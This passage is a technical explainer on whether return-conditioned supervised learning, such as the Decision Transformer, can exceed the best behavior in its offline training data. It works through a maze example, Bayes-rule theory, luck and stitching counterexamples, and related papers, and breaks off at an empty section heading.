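# Whether return-conditioned models can exceed the best behavior in their training data

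## How a model is told to earn a high return

Return-conditioned supervised learning (RCSL) trains a decision-making model on records of what an agent (a robot, a game-playing program, a person) did and how much reward it earned. The model learns which actions tended to go with which total rewards, or returns. A user then asks for a high return, and the model produces the kind of action that went with high returns in the records. The best-known example is the Decision Transformer, which uses the type of neural network behind large language models. Researchers have argued over whether such a model can outdo the best behavior in its records, partly because they do not all compare it with the same baseline.

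### A maze and its records

In an invented example, a robot starts in room S of a small maze and has to reach the exit, X. It loses one point for each move, except the move into the exit, which earns ten. The attempt ends after nine moves if the robot has not reached the exit.

In reinforcement learning, the room where the robot stands is the *state*, the move it makes is the *action*, and the points that follow are the *reward*. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A *trajectory* is the full sequence of states, actions and rewards in one attempt, and its *return* is the sum of those rewards. Many researchers also shrink later rewards using a discount factor slightly below one, which the maze example doesn't need.

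In most reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error, adjusting its actions according to their results. In offline reinforcement learning, it must instead learn a policy from a fixed set of recorded trajectories, without interacting with the environment. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in their tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give medical treatment as a case where this may be the only option, because clinicians would not let a partly trained policy treat patients. The rule or mixture of rules that produced the recorded actions is called the *behavior policy*, and the learner need not know what it was.

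The maze has three recorded trajectories:

```
Run 1   S → A → J → C → D → E → F → X     return  4
Run 2   S → P → Q → R → J → G → X         return  5
Run 3   back and forth between S and B    return −9
```

Run 1 takes a quick route to junction J and then wanders. Run 2 takes a long route to J but leaves it by a short one. Run 3 never gets out.

### Labels, training and the command

The simplest way to use such records is to imitate them. Behavior cloning trains a model to predict the recorded action from the state, and it imitates the hopeless Run 3 as readily as Run 2. RCSL adds one number to the input, the run's return. *Reward-Conditioned Policies* (Kumar, Peng and Levine, 2019) explains that a mediocre run is good supervision for a mediocre policy. Run 1, for example, is a poor guide to solving the maze but can still teach the model how to score 4.

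Before training, the user labels every recorded action with its *return-to-go*, the sum of the rewards from that step to the end of the trajectory:

$$g_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_H$$

where $H$ is the last step. For Run 1 the labels come out like this.

| State | Action | Reward | Return-to-go |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | go to A | −1 | 4 |
| A | go to J | −1 | 5 |
| J | go to C | −1 | 6 |
| C | go to D | −1 | 7 |
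| D | go to E | −1 | 8 |
| E | go to F | −1 | 9 |
| F | go to X | +10 | 10 |

The labels rise because the sum no longer includes past penalties. In Run 2, they rise from 5 in S to 9 in J, where the robot turns toward G.

Training is then ordinary supervised learning. The model $\pi$ takes a state and a label and outputs a probability for each action, and the training procedure adjusts its parameters to make the recorded actions as probable as possible (maximum likelihood). In symbols, it minimizes

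$$-\sum_{\text{trajectories}} \sum_{t} \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t, g_t)$$

Given enough data and a flexible enough network, the model reproduces how the behavior policy acted when the labeled return followed. In J, for example, a label of 6 leads to C and a label of 9 leads to G. The procedure does not score actions as good or bad.

At run time, the user places the robot in S and supplies the label as a command, say a return of 5. Only Run 2 has the label 5 in S, so the model outputs "go to P". The move earns a reward of −1, which the program subtracts from the command, giving 5 − (−1) = 6. The next input is P with 6, which again matches Run 2, and so on through J with 9 until the robot reaches the exit with a total of 5. The robot earns the commanded return because the model has replayed a run that earned exactly that much.

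If the user commands 7, no recorded action in S has that label, but the network accepts any number and still outputs some action. The input is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the training data, so the output depends on how the network happens to extrapolate. Researchers have chosen the command in different ways. For four Atari games, the appendix to the Decision Transformer paper lists commands of about one or about five times the highest return in the dataset. For most simulated walking and reaching tasks, the same appendix bases the commands on an expert policy's score. In *RvS*, Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues (2021) tuned the command separately for each task. On one walking task, scored so that 100 means expert performance, a command of 100 produced a return of about 70, while a command of 110 produced about 105. They had no good way to find such a command without trying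 it in the environment.

In 2019, Kumar and colleagues proposed the method for agents that keep collecting new data, at the same time as Jürgen Schmidhuber and co-workers. The Decision Transformer made it popular for fixed datasets in 2021. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues named the family RCSL in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (2022).

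### What the model sees

The version of Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, treats a trajectory as a sentence. Its "words" come in threes, a return-to-go, a state and an action:

$$(\hat R_1, s_1, a_1, \hat R_2, s_2, a_2, \dots)$$

Run 2 begins (5, S, go to P, 6, P, go to Q, 7, Q, go to R, ...). The input covers the last $K$ steps, or $3K$ tokens. Chen and colleagues set $K$ to 30 for most of their Atari games, 50 for Pong, and 20 for the simulated walking tasks. A separate layer for each kind of item turns it into a vector, and a learned vector for the time step is added. A GPT-style transformer then processes the sequence, with a mask that keeps later items from influencing earlier predictions. The network predicts each action from the position of the state just before it. At run time, the program appends the new state and the reduced command after every move, drops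 anything older than $K$ steps, and runs the network again.

Emmons and colleagues asked how much of this machinery the method needs. Their model, RvS, is a feedforward network with two hidden layers that takes only the current state and the commanded outcome as input. The command is the average reward per remaining step instead of the sum, so Run 2 would start with 5/9 instead of 5. A second variant replaces the number with a goal, such as a location in a maze.

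A model whose input includes the path so far can behave differently from one whose input doesn't, at a room where two runs cross. Suppose the robot reaches J by way of A with 9 points still to earn. A network that receives only the room and the return-to-go gets the same input here as in Run 2. In RvS, the inputs don't match exactly because the return is averaged over the remaining moves. The robot has seven moves left, which gives 9/7 per move, while Run 2 reached J with five moves left, which gives 9/5. The RvS input still leaves out the rooms visited on the way. A Decision Transformer also has A in its context, and no recorded run passes through A and then has 9 points to go at J.

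### Dynamic programming and stitching

Run 1 knows a good way to J, so to speak, and Run 2 a good way out of it. Joining the two gives a route that nobody recorded:

```
Run 1      S → A → J → C → D → E → F → X     return 4
Run 2      S → P → Q → R → J → G → X         return 5
Stitched   S → A → J → G → X                 return 7
```

The traditional methods of reinforcement learning find this route by dynamic programming. They estimate a value $Q(s,a)$ for each action in each state and compute it from the values one step later. The rule in Q-learning, the classic example, is

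$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, here 1. Each application of the rule is a *backup*, because value moves backward from later states to earlier ones.

The value of each move can be computed backward from the exit. Going from G to the exit is worth 10, so going from J to G is worth −1 + 10 = 9. Going from J to C is worth 6 because of the long wander that follows, so the best action in J is worth 9. Going from A to J is therefore worth −1 + 9 = 8, even though the only run that made this move earned just 5 from A onward. Going from S to A is then worth −1 + 8 = 7, while going from S to P is worth 5. A robot that takes the highest-valued action in each room follows the stitched route.

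RCSL labels the move from A to J with 5, while dynamic programming gives it a value of 8. The two numbers differ because the return-to-go label adds up the rewards from the rest of one particular run, while the dynamic programming backup uses the best continuation from any run that passed through J.

Definitions of *stitching* vary slightly. *Graph-Assisted Stitching for Offline Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines it as combining segments of different trajectories into new ones that are not in the dataset, and adds that earlier offline algorithms did this implicitly through their backups. *Elastic Decision Transformer* (Wu, Wang and Hamaya, 2023) also requires the result to be optimal or nearly optimal. For the question of exceeding the data, the useful definition falls between these two and requires the combined trajectory to be better than any of those it came from. Levine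 and colleagues give the example of a cooking robot that learns to make onion and carrot soup after making one soup with onions and meat and another with carrots and cucumbers. A recent textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), still lists trajectory stitching as "the central limitation" in its chapter on Decision Transformers.

*Decision Transformer*, by Chen and colleagues, opens with the task of finding short paths in a network of 20 nodes, which its appendix describes in detail. The training data were 1,000 random walks of ten steps each. The model predicts the return-to-go as well as the action, rather than taking a return from the user. The program multiplies the predicted return probabilities by a weighting that strongly favors short paths, so the model in effect sets its own high target. The resulting paths were close to the shortest possible. Most copied a stretch of a recorded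 walk, but 15.8% appeared in no walk and joined pieces of several. This is evidence that a transformer trained on returns can stitch in a small environment with no randomness. It is hard to say how much the weighting contributed, and Chen and colleagues used it in none of their other experiments.

Dynamic programming has its own weakness, which is a reason to do without it. The maximum in the backup may range over actions that no run contains. A network still outputs values for those actions, and when it overestimates one, the maximum picks the overestimate and the next backup spreads the error. In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) trained two agents side by side with the same algorithm on the same data from a simulated hopping robot. One agent collected the data, and the other, which only learned from them, did far worse in every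 trial. To address this, they kept the learner close to recorded actions. They proved that in a deterministic world with finitely many states, Q-learning under this restriction does at least as well as the behavior policy from any state in the data.

### Four things "better than the data" can mean

The maze has four numbers against which one could measure a trained model.

| Yardstick | Value in the maze | What it takes to exceed it |
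|---|---|---|
| Average return of the data | 0 | Favoring good runs over bad ones |
| Best recorded return | 5 | Joining parts of different runs, or a new action |
| Best stitched return | 7 | An action that no run contains |
| True optimum | 9 | Impossible |

The true optimum is 9 because room A has a door straight to the exit, and no run ever opened it.

The average return measures how good the recorded behavior was overall, and *A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses it this way. Exceeding it is not much of an achievement, because plain behavior cloning should already reach it, as Swazinna, Udluft and Runkler point out in *Measuring Data Quality for Dataset Selection in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Percentile behavior cloning, which imitates only the top few percent of trajectories, can exceed it without stitching. This is especially easy on some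 standard test datasets, where half the runs come from an expert and half from a mediocre policy. A model that copies only the expert half will far exceed the average without learning anything the expert did not do.

The best recorded return is a harder test, and Swazinna and colleagues call it the more interesting reference point. It is also a slightly odd one, because it comes from a single lucky or skillful attempt, while researchers usually score a trained model by its average return over many attempts. This makes no difference in a maze with no randomness.

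Papers switch between these two yardsticks. *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) first says that RCSL is limited by the quality of the policy that generated the data, but its argument leads to a different limit, the best trajectory in the dataset. In the maze, the first limit is 0 and the second is 5. The paper illustrates the second limit with a toy example in which three recorded runs have returns of 80, 81 and 75. RCSL can at best reproduce the 81, although a mixture of actions from different runs would earn more.

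The best stitched return is the most that any policy can earn using only state-action pairs found in the data. One can think of it as the optimum of the smaller world that the dataset describes. *Offline Reinforcement Learning Hands-On* (2020) says that offline learners are limited to the best policy for this smaller world. Fujimoto and colleagues proved a version of this claim, showing that Q-learning on a fixed dataset converges to the optimal values of a world whose transition probabilities are the frequencies in that dataset. In the maze example, this smaller world has no door from A to the exit.

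A model could still go through that door. If the robot sees the exit sign above it, and similar signs have led to exits elsewhere in the records, a neural network may generalize correctly to an action that no run contains. This ability is different from stitching, and a return above the best stitched return would be evidence for it. Levine and colleagues warn that if the data never include a region of high reward, the learner may have no way of discovering it.

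The order of the last three yardsticks depends on the maze being deterministic. Suppose the maze had a room with a slot machine that pays 100 points once in a thousand tries and otherwise nothing, and one recorded run happened to win. The best recorded return would then be close to 100, far above what even the optimal policy earns on average. A model told to earn 100 in that maze could do so only by luck.

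## What theory guarantees when a return is commanded

Suppose a network had unlimited data and enough capacity to fit them perfectly. Its action probabilities would then follow from the behavior policy by a short formula, which is the starting point for the theory of Brandfonbrener and colleagues. Let $\beta(a \mid s)$ be the probability that the behavior policy takes action $a$ in state $s$. Let $P_\beta(g \mid s, a)$ be the probability that the run then goes on to earn exactly $g$, and let $P_\beta(g \mid s)$ be the same probability averaged over the actions the behavior policy might take. Bayes' rule gives

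$$\pi(a \mid s, g) = \beta(a \mid s)\,\frac{P_\beta(g \mid s, a)}{P_\beta(g \mid s)}$$

The policy reweights the action frequencies in the training data. An action becomes more likely if the commanded return followed it at a higher rate than it followed the other actions in that state. In room J of the maze, half the recorded moves go to C and half to G. A return-to-go of 9 followed every move to G and no move to C, so the overall probability of a 9 in J is one half. A command of 9 therefore gives G a probability of ½ × 1 ÷ ½ = 1 and C a probability of 0.

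The formula gives zero probability to any action the behavior policy never takes, because $\beta$ is zero whatever the command, so the robot will never open the door from A to the exit. If a return never followed from a state, the denominator is zero and the formula is undefined, so the theory does not cover a network's extrapolation to that command. The fraction also doesn't account for why a return followed an action, so a lucky win counts as much as a skillful one.

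### A bound on the shortfall

Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved a limit on how far the policy can fall short of its command. They consider runs of $H$ steps with rewards between 0 and 1, so no return exceeds $H$. The average return of a policy $\pi$ is $J(\pi)$. The commanded return-to-go in state $s$ is $f(s)$, so $f(s_1)$ is the number the user supplies at the start, and $\pi_f$ is the policy that results. The theorem has three conditions:

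- *Return coverage.* From every starting state, the behavior policy earns exactly the commanded return with probability at least $\alpha_f$.
- *Near-determinism.* Each action in each state has a usual reward and a usual next state, and anything else happens with probability at most $\epsilon$. The starting state may be random.
- *Consistency.* After each move, the command falls by exactly the reward just received, as it does in the maze.

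The average shortfall then satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[f(s_1)] - J(\pi_f) \le \epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha_f} + 2\right)H^2$$

In a run of $H$ steps, the chance of at least one surprise is at most $\epsilon H$, and a surprise can lower the return by at most $H$ points, which gives the $\epsilon H^2$ part of the right-hand side. The term with $1/\alpha_f$ comes from the denominator in Bayes' rule. If the commanded return is rare, surprises may account for a large share of the runs that earned it, and the model copies the actions in those runs as if they had caused the result.

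The bound weakens quickly as the commanded return becomes rarer in the data. Consider runs of ten steps in which one move per thousand has an unexpected outcome. If one recorded run in ten earned the commanded return, the shortfall is at most 0.001 × 12 × 100 = 1.2 points out of a possible 10. If only one in a hundred earned it, the bound is 10.2 points, which guarantees nothing because it exceeds the maximum return.

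Under one corollary, the RCSL policy's average return is within $\epsilon(1/\alpha_f + 3)H^2$ of the optimum if the command is suitably chosen. Under another, the policy is optimal if the world is fully deterministic, the command equals the best achievable return from each starting state, and the behavior policy sometimes earns that return. Both guarantees require the user to know the right return in advance and the data to contain runs that earned it, whereas dynamic programming requires neither.

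### Why the best recorded return is a ceiling

In a deterministic world ($\epsilon = 0$), the proof gives the exact probability of every sequence of moves. The Bayes formula for the first move contains the probability of earning the full command after that move, divided by the probability of earning it from the start. The move brings a known reward and leads to a known state $s_2$. Earning the full command after the move is therefore the same event as earning the reduced command from $s_2$, and the probability of that event is the denominator in the formula for the second move. The two cancel. The same happens at every later step, which leaves

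$$P(a_1, \dots, a_H \mid s_1) = \frac{\mathbb{1}[g = f(s_1)]}{P_\beta(f(s_1) \mid s_1)}\,\prod_{t=1}^{H} \beta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The product is the probability that the behavior policy would make these moves. The indicator $\mathbb{1}[g = f(s_1)]$ equals 1 if the moves earn exactly the commanded return and 0 otherwise, and the denominator rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one. The result is the behavior policy restricted to runs that earn exactly the commanded return. It earns what the user commands, so a command found in the data cannot yield more than the best recorded return.

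The cancellation assumes that the behavior policy chooses actions from the state alone. Suppose instead that three robots with different habits made the records, and that the network receives only the current room, the time and the remaining command. The network can switch from one robot's run to another's partway through, but it still cannot earn more than the command. At every step, the move it copies comes from a recorded run with the same amount left to earn, so the rewards add up to the original command.

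The ceiling depends on which runs the data contain. In the maze it is 5, although the recorded moves can be combined into a better route. Suppose instead that one randomizing robot had produced the data, going from S to A a third of the time and from J to G half the time, regardless of how it reached J. One run in six would then take the stitched route and earn 7, so a few dozen runs would very probably raise the best recorded return from 5 to 7, and a command of 7 would reproduce the route. More data from three robots with fixed routes would only add copies of the same three runs. The optimality corollary can therefore hold for a method that, as the same authors show, cannot stitch in general, because the randomizing policy has already produced the stitched route by chance.

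### Commands that only luck can meet

The ceiling argument fails when the best recorded run may owe its return to chance, as with the slot machine. Brandfonbrener and colleagues illustrate this with one-step decisions. Their formulas contain $\epsilon$, which is 0.1 in the numbers below.

In the first example, one action returns 0.9 for certain. The other is a gamble that returns 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. The behavior policy picks each half the time. The highest return in the data is 1, so a user might command 1. The sure action never returns 1, so $P_\beta(1 \mid s, a)$ is zero for it, and the Bayes formula puts all the probability on the gamble. The conditioned policy gets an average return of 0.1, while plain imitation would get 0.5, the average in the data.

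Here, commanding 0.9 instead solves the problem, because the policy then takes the sure action every time. In the second example, no command solves the problem. Both actions are gambles that return 1 or 0. The good one returns 1 with probability 0.9 and the bad one with probability 0.1, but the behavior policy picks the good one only a tenth of the time. Wins from the two actions are therefore equally common, since 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.9 × 0.1. A policy commanded to return 1 picks each action half the time and averages 0.5. The only other return in the data is 0, and a policy commanded to return 0 picks the good gamble about 1% of the time and averages about 0.11.

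| | Sure thing or gamble | Two gambles |
|---|---|---|
| Average return of the data | 0.5 | 0.18 |
| Policy commanded to earn 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Best possible policy | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Best recorded return | 1 | 1 |
| Shortfall from the command | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Largest shortfall the theorem allows | 2.2 | 0.76 |

The policy does worse than the data average in one example and better in the other, but in both it falls well short of the optimum, even with unlimited data and a perfect network. Percentile behavior cloning, which would copy only the winning runs, leads to the same choices as commanding a return of 1.

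### Two repairs for the luck problem

One fix is to replace each run's own return with an average over similar runs. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) proposes a method called ESPER that does this. ESPER first sorts the recorded runs into groups so that knowing a run's group doesn't help predict where an action leads. It then estimates each group's average return. Finally, it trains the policy to predict actions from the state and that average.

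The constraint prevents the grouping from separating winning runs from losing ones. If winning and losing the gambles lead to different rooms, a group of only winning runs could be used to predict the next room, so the constraint rules it out. Runs can still be grouped by the gamble chosen, because the agent controls that choice. In the second example, the two groups have averages of 0.9 and 0.1, and a user who commands 0.9 gets the good gamble every time.

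In *Dichotomy of Control*, Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) object that ESPER ignores randomness in the rewards themselves, and that two groups with very different behavior may share the same average return, in which case a command for that return blends the two behaviors. They also give a counterexample to the theorem behind ESPER, according to which a policy conditioned on a group should produce only runs found in that group. In the counterexample, an agent makes two moves, each either 0 or 1, and the data contain all four combinations equally often. One group holds the runs 00 and 11, the other 01 and 10. The world is deterministic, so neither group contains any information about chance and the constraint holds. But a policy that sees only the group and the present state picks each move with probability one half, so in the first group it produces 01 or 10 half the time. Paster and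 colleagues later added a correction to their theory.

Yang and colleagues replace the return input with a vector $z$. A second network computes $z$ from the whole run, and the policy learns to predict actions from the history and $z$. During training, a penalty pushes the mutual information between $z$ and each reward, and between $z$ and each next state, toward zero, given everything up to and including the action. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and it is zero when they are independent. The vector can therefore carry information about what the agent will do, but not about the chance in rewards and transitions. An older approach limits the total amount of information in $z$. Yang and colleagues argue that this fails because a strict limit also removes information about the actions, while a loose one lets in information about chance.

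At run time the program draws many candidate vectors $z$, predicts the average return $V(z)$ for each and gives the policy the vector with the highest prediction. Yang and colleagues proved that $V(z)$ equals the average return the policy earns with that $z$, assuming that rewards and transitions in the data follow the true probabilities and that the networks make no errors. Because this guarantee concerns the average return rather than the exact set of runs, it also holds for a policy that sees only the current state, provided that rewards and transitions depend only on the current state and action.

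They first tested the method on the two-gamble problem, with 1,000 samples and several values of $\epsilon$ from 0.1 to 0.5. At every value, return conditioning split its choices evenly and their method matched the optimal policy. They also tested it on *FrozenLake*, a small grid world in which the agent sometimes slips sideways, using data from a trained agent that made a random move 30%, 50% or 70% of the time. With 30% random moves, their method and the Decision Transformer scored about the same. With 70%, the Decision Transformer did little better than plain behavior cloning, while their method still learned a reasonable policy.

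Yang and colleagues describe choosing $z$ as a way to get better-than-dataset behavior, which is correct if that means beating the data's average return. Under the assumptions of their theorem, however, $V(z)$ is an average of recorded returns, so the policy's average return cannot exceed the best recorded return. Both repairs help the user pick the recorded behavior that does well on average, but neither raises this limit. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their method still falls short on stitching.

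### When good runs are too rare

RCSL may need an impractical amount of data even in a deterministic environment. Brandfonbrener and colleagues constructed a deterministic example with four states, in which the first move leads to either a good branch or a poor one. In the good branch, one action gives 1 point and keeps the agent there, so it can collect another point at the next step. The poor branch works the same way but gives half a point. After any other action, the agent gets no more points. The behavior policy picks each branch half the time, but it takes the rewarded action only 10% of the time in the good branch and 50% of the time in the poor one.

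In the good branch, earning $k$ points takes $k$ rewarded actions in a row, which has probability proportional to $0.1^k$. In the poor branch it takes $2k$ actions, with probability proportional to $0.5^{2k} = 0.25^k$. A command of 3 therefore makes the poor branch about sixteen times as likely as the good one, and larger commands increase this ratio. Only a command above $H/2$ rules out the poor branch, which yields at most half a point per step. The behavior policy earns such a return with probability at most $10^{-H/2}$, so it takes on the order of $10^{H/2}$ runs to collect one example.

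With a horizon of 20 steps, that is ten billion runs. A dataset of a thousand runs would probably have a best recorded return of about 4.5, from a streak of nine or so paying actions in the poor branch. Commanding 4.5 then sends the agent down the poor branch, where it earns 4.5, while the optimal policy earns 19. Dynamic programming needs examples of the individual moves and can compute the result of repeating them. A few hundred runs are enough for it, since the paying action in the good branch appears in about one run in twenty.

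The same weakness appears in the general bound for finite data. The shortfall caused by imperfect training is at most

$$\frac{C_f}{\alpha_f}\,H^2\sqrt{2L}$$

where $L$ is the remaining prediction error and $C_f$ limits how much more often the new policy visits any state than the behavior policy did. Return coverage $\alpha_f$ now has to hold in every state and not only at the start. It is in the denominator, and the four-state example shows that it can shrink exponentially as runs get longer. The part of the error that comes from having limited data falls with the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving it takes sixteen times as many. Brandfonbrener and colleagues do not know whether that rate can be improved.

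Their analysis of percentile behavior cloning gives nearly the same result. In a deterministic world, copying the runs above some return threshold earns at least that threshold, so RCSL has no advantage in the return it can reach. RCSL may still benefit from training on all the data, since the network may learn how the environment works even from poor runs. But its learning problem is harder, because the network has to represent a different behavior for every return.

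Dynamic programming also cannot solve some problems with a reasonable amount of data. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes a 2021 result by Andrea Zanette in which only one path through a tree of choices is good. If the data do not include the leaf at the end of that path, no offline method can tell which way to go at the root, and the number of samples needed grows as $2^H$. However, RCSL needs the whole good path to occur within one run, while dynamic programming can combine pieces of it from different runs.

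### Bellman completeness, a condition RCSL avoids

These comparisons don't account for the network that stores the values. In a small maze, Q-learning can use a table with one entry per state and action. With a network, each round of training computes new target values by applying the backup to the network's current estimates, then fits the network to those targets. If the network cannot represent the targets, the fit has an error, which carries over into the next round's targets.

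*Realizability* requires that the network can represent the correct final values. *Bellman completeness* is the stronger requirement that, for every function the network can represent, it can also represent the result of applying the backup to that function. A larger network may still fail to satisfy it, because the network can represent more functions and must also represent the backup of each one. Rawat calls Bellman completeness a strong assumption. RCSL has no backups, so its network only has to represent one policy.

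Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023) proved in *Free from Bellman Completeness* that the network needed for Bellman completeness can be much larger than the one RCSL needs. They built a family of deterministic worlds with $3u + 3$ states and two actions, where $u$ sets the size. The optimal policy generated three quarters of the data. The other runs deviate from it at a single step, and together the runs contain every action in every state. For any $u$, an RCSL network with 16 neurons in one hidden layer can represent the optimal policy. A Q-network needs only two neurons to represent the correct values, but to satisfy Bellman completeness as well, it needs at least $(u-2)/2$, a number that grows linearly with the number of states.

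The reason is that the Q-network can output zero everywhere, and the backup of that function is the reward function itself. In these worlds the reward zigzags between odd and even states over a stretch of $u$ states. Each neuron contributes a line with a single bend, which can account for at most two of the $u - 2$ changes of slope. The zigzags cancel out in the final values, but Q-learning has to fit the reward function before it can reach those simpler values.

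Zhou and colleagues also ran simulations with ten values of $u$, from 16 to 160. RCSL with 16 neurons earned the optimal return every time. Q-learning never did at any of the five network widths tested. In 47 of the 50 combinations of $u$ and width, it fell exactly one point short, which is the return of a policy that always takes the first action. One point is a small loss, since the optimal return under the paper's reward formula, before scaling, is 66 points in the smallest world and 642 in the largest. The widest networks, with $4u$ neurons, or about eight times the theorem's minimum, did no better. The theorem shows that a condition for Q-learning's guarantees fails in narrow networks, but something else may have caused the failures in wide ones.

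A second test used a simulated ball in a maze, with data that included optimal runs. Across five network widths, RCSL averaged 90 to 113 points. Conservative Q-learning, a variant of Q-learning that lowers its estimates for actions missing from the data, averaged 12 to 38. This supports the claim that RCSL is easier to train when good runs are available. RCSL's average was below the best recorded return, 137.9, at every width.

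## Proofs that return-conditioned learning cannot stitch

RCSL did well in Zhou and colleagues' simulations partly because the data contained optimal runs. When every recorded run goes wrong somewhere, a model has to join the good parts of different runs to do better. Researchers have built tiny deterministic worlds in which RCSL fails to do this, so luck doesn't explain the failures.

### A good ending that belongs to another run

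The example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues has three states, $s_0$, $s_1$ and $s_2$, and each run lasts two steps. Two processes produced the data. Process 1 always starts in $s_0$, picks its first action at random, and takes the bad action whenever it reaches $s_2$. Process 2 always starts in $s_1$, goes to $s_2$ and takes the good action there, which earns 1 point.

```
Process 1   s0 → s2, bad action        return 0
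Process 1   s0, other first action     return 0
Process 2   s1 → s2, good action       return 1
```

For a trained model starting in $s_0$, the best plan is to go to $s_2$ and take the good action. The data contain both moves, but never in the same run.

The highest return in the data is 1, so a user might command 1. No run from $s_0$ ever earned 1, so the denominator in the Bayes formula is zero and the result is undefined. The formula is defined only for a command of 0. Every run from $s_0$ earned 0, so conditioning on 0 favors neither first action, and the model goes to $s_2$ half the time. The command there is still 0, and every recorded run that earned 0 from $s_2$ took the bad action, so the model copies that action and earns 0.

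Dynamic programming solves the problem in two backups. The good action in $s_2$ has value 1, so going from $s_0$ to $s_2$ has value 0 + 1 = 1, even though the run with the good action started elsewhere.

A user could command 0 in $s_0$ and then raise the command to 1 in $s_2$. The model would then earn 1 whenever it reached $s_2$, or 0.5 on average. This breaks the rule that the command falls by exactly the reward received, and Liu and colleagues later based a training method on dropping that rule. Raising the command this way doesn't work for a Decision Transformer, whose input also includes the starting state $s_0$, because no recorded run that began there still had 1 point to earn in $s_2$.

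### Two worlds with the same labels

Zhou and colleagues regarded this as an intuitive counterexample not backed by a theorem, and proved two theorems. One covers any RCSL method whose network takes only the current state and the return-to-go as input. For every such method, there is a deterministic environment, and a dataset containing every action in every state, for which the method's average return is at least 0.5 below the optimum.

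The proof uses two worlds, each with a single state and two actions, L and R. In its shortest version, each run has two steps. In World 1, R gives a reward of 1 at the first step and L gives a reward of 1 at the second. In World 2, L gives a reward of 1 at both steps. All other actions give no reward. Each dataset contains two kinds of run in equal numbers.

| World | Recorded run | Rewards | Returns-to-go |
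|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | L, L | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 1 | R, R | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 2 | L, R | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 2 | R, L | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

RCSL training splits the runs into separate examples, each with a state, a label and an action. In both worlds, the first step gives one example each of L and R, both with label 1. The second step gives one example of L with label 1 and one of R with label 0. The training sets are identical, so RCSL learns the same policy in both worlds.

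The optimal return is 2 in both worlds, but reaching it takes R then L in World 1 and L then L in World 2. Suppose the policy, when conditioned on a return of 2, chooses L first with probability $p$. Its average first reward is $1-p$ in World 1 and $p$ in World 2. These add up to 1, so in at least one world the policy gets at most half a point on average at the first step, where the optimal policy gets a full point.

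This argument holds for every value of $p$, so it covers any way a network might extrapolate to the unseen command of 2. It does not apply to Q-learning, which trains on the rewards themselves, and these differ between the worlds. It may not apply to a Decision Transformer either, because the difference between successive returns-to-go in its input is the reward.

The theorem shows only that RCSL misses the optimum, although Zhou and colleagues present it as proof that RCSL cannot stitch. For example, a network could also receive the step number as input. At the first step, L and R are equally common under the only label, so the network might well choose evenly when commanded to earn 2. At the second step, the higher label goes with L, so it would plausibly choose L whether the remaining command is 1 or 2. In both worlds, half of this policy's runs would be stitched runs that nobody recorded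 and that earn 2, and the rest would earn 1. The average of 1.5 is the most the theorem allows, and it exceeds the best recorded return of 1.

The guaranteed loss also stays at half a point however long the runs are. With 100 steps, the recorded runs earn 50 and the optimum is 100, so an average of 99.5 would be consistent with the theorem.

### What a Decision Transformer does with an unseen command

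Zhou and colleagues' other theorem covers Decision Transformers with any context length. Its example works like World 2, except that the state changes after the first step. L gives 1 point and R gives none. One recorded run takes L then R, and the other takes R then L.

Both runs start in the same state with the same label, 1, but take different actions there. Training to maximize the probability of the recorded actions therefore gives each action a probability of one half. If the user commands 2, the input is new to the network. Zhou and colleagues assume that the network treats it like some mixture of recorded inputs that end in the same state. The only recorded input that ends in the starting state has label 1, so the network still picks each action half the time. Picking R loses a point, so the network averages at most 1.5 instead of 2.

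The theorem depends entirely on this assumption. Zhou and colleagues defend it by viewing a new input as an interpolation between recorded ones, and by arguing that in most worlds the states are unrelated, so what is learned about one state does not apply to another.

An experiment in the appendix of Ghugare, Geist and colleagues (2024), in *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning*, allows a check. They trained Decision Transformers to reach a goal state instead of a return, on data from two policies whose routes cross:

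```
            Top
             ↑
Left  →  Crossing  →  Right
             ↑
          Bottom
```

One policy always moves up, from Bottom to Top, and the other always moves right, from Left to Right. The test is to get from Bottom to Right, which takes one move up and one move right. In the data, the only action at Bottom is up. Under Zhou and colleagues' assumption, every network should therefore start by moving up.

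Only three of ten networks reached the goal. The other seven went right because they had learned to do so whenever the goal was Right, regardless of the state. Both this shortcut and the one the three successful networks learned fit the training data perfectly. Ghugare and colleagues then changed the data so that the action at the starting state depended on the goal, and no network succeeded. They also repeated the experiment in a larger world.

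| World | Original data | Data with the shortcut removed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 states, 2 moves | 3 of 10 succeeded | 0 of 10 |
| 7 states, 3 moves | 10 of 10 succeeded | 0 of 10 |

Seven of the ten networks in the smaller world applied what they had learned in one state to another, so the assumption does not describe these transformers well. The transfer hurt here because the right action for a goal depends on where the agent is, but it could help when the network is conditioned on returns. In the example of Zhou and colleagues, label 1 goes with L in the second state and label 0 goes with R. A network that applied "a higher label means L" to the first state would play L in both states and earn 2. The assumption rules out this kind of generalization, so the theorem doesn't show that a real Decision Transformer would fail in that example.

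Evidence from larger tasks is also mixed. *Decision Transformer* reports that on the Atari game Seaquest, the model could extrapolate to commands above the best recorded return. On simulated walking data, *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that the Decision Transformer's performance stayed steady as the command varied, while that of RvS dropped steeply. The response to an unseen command thus depends on the network, so no single assumption can describe it in general.

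### Pairs that no single run joins

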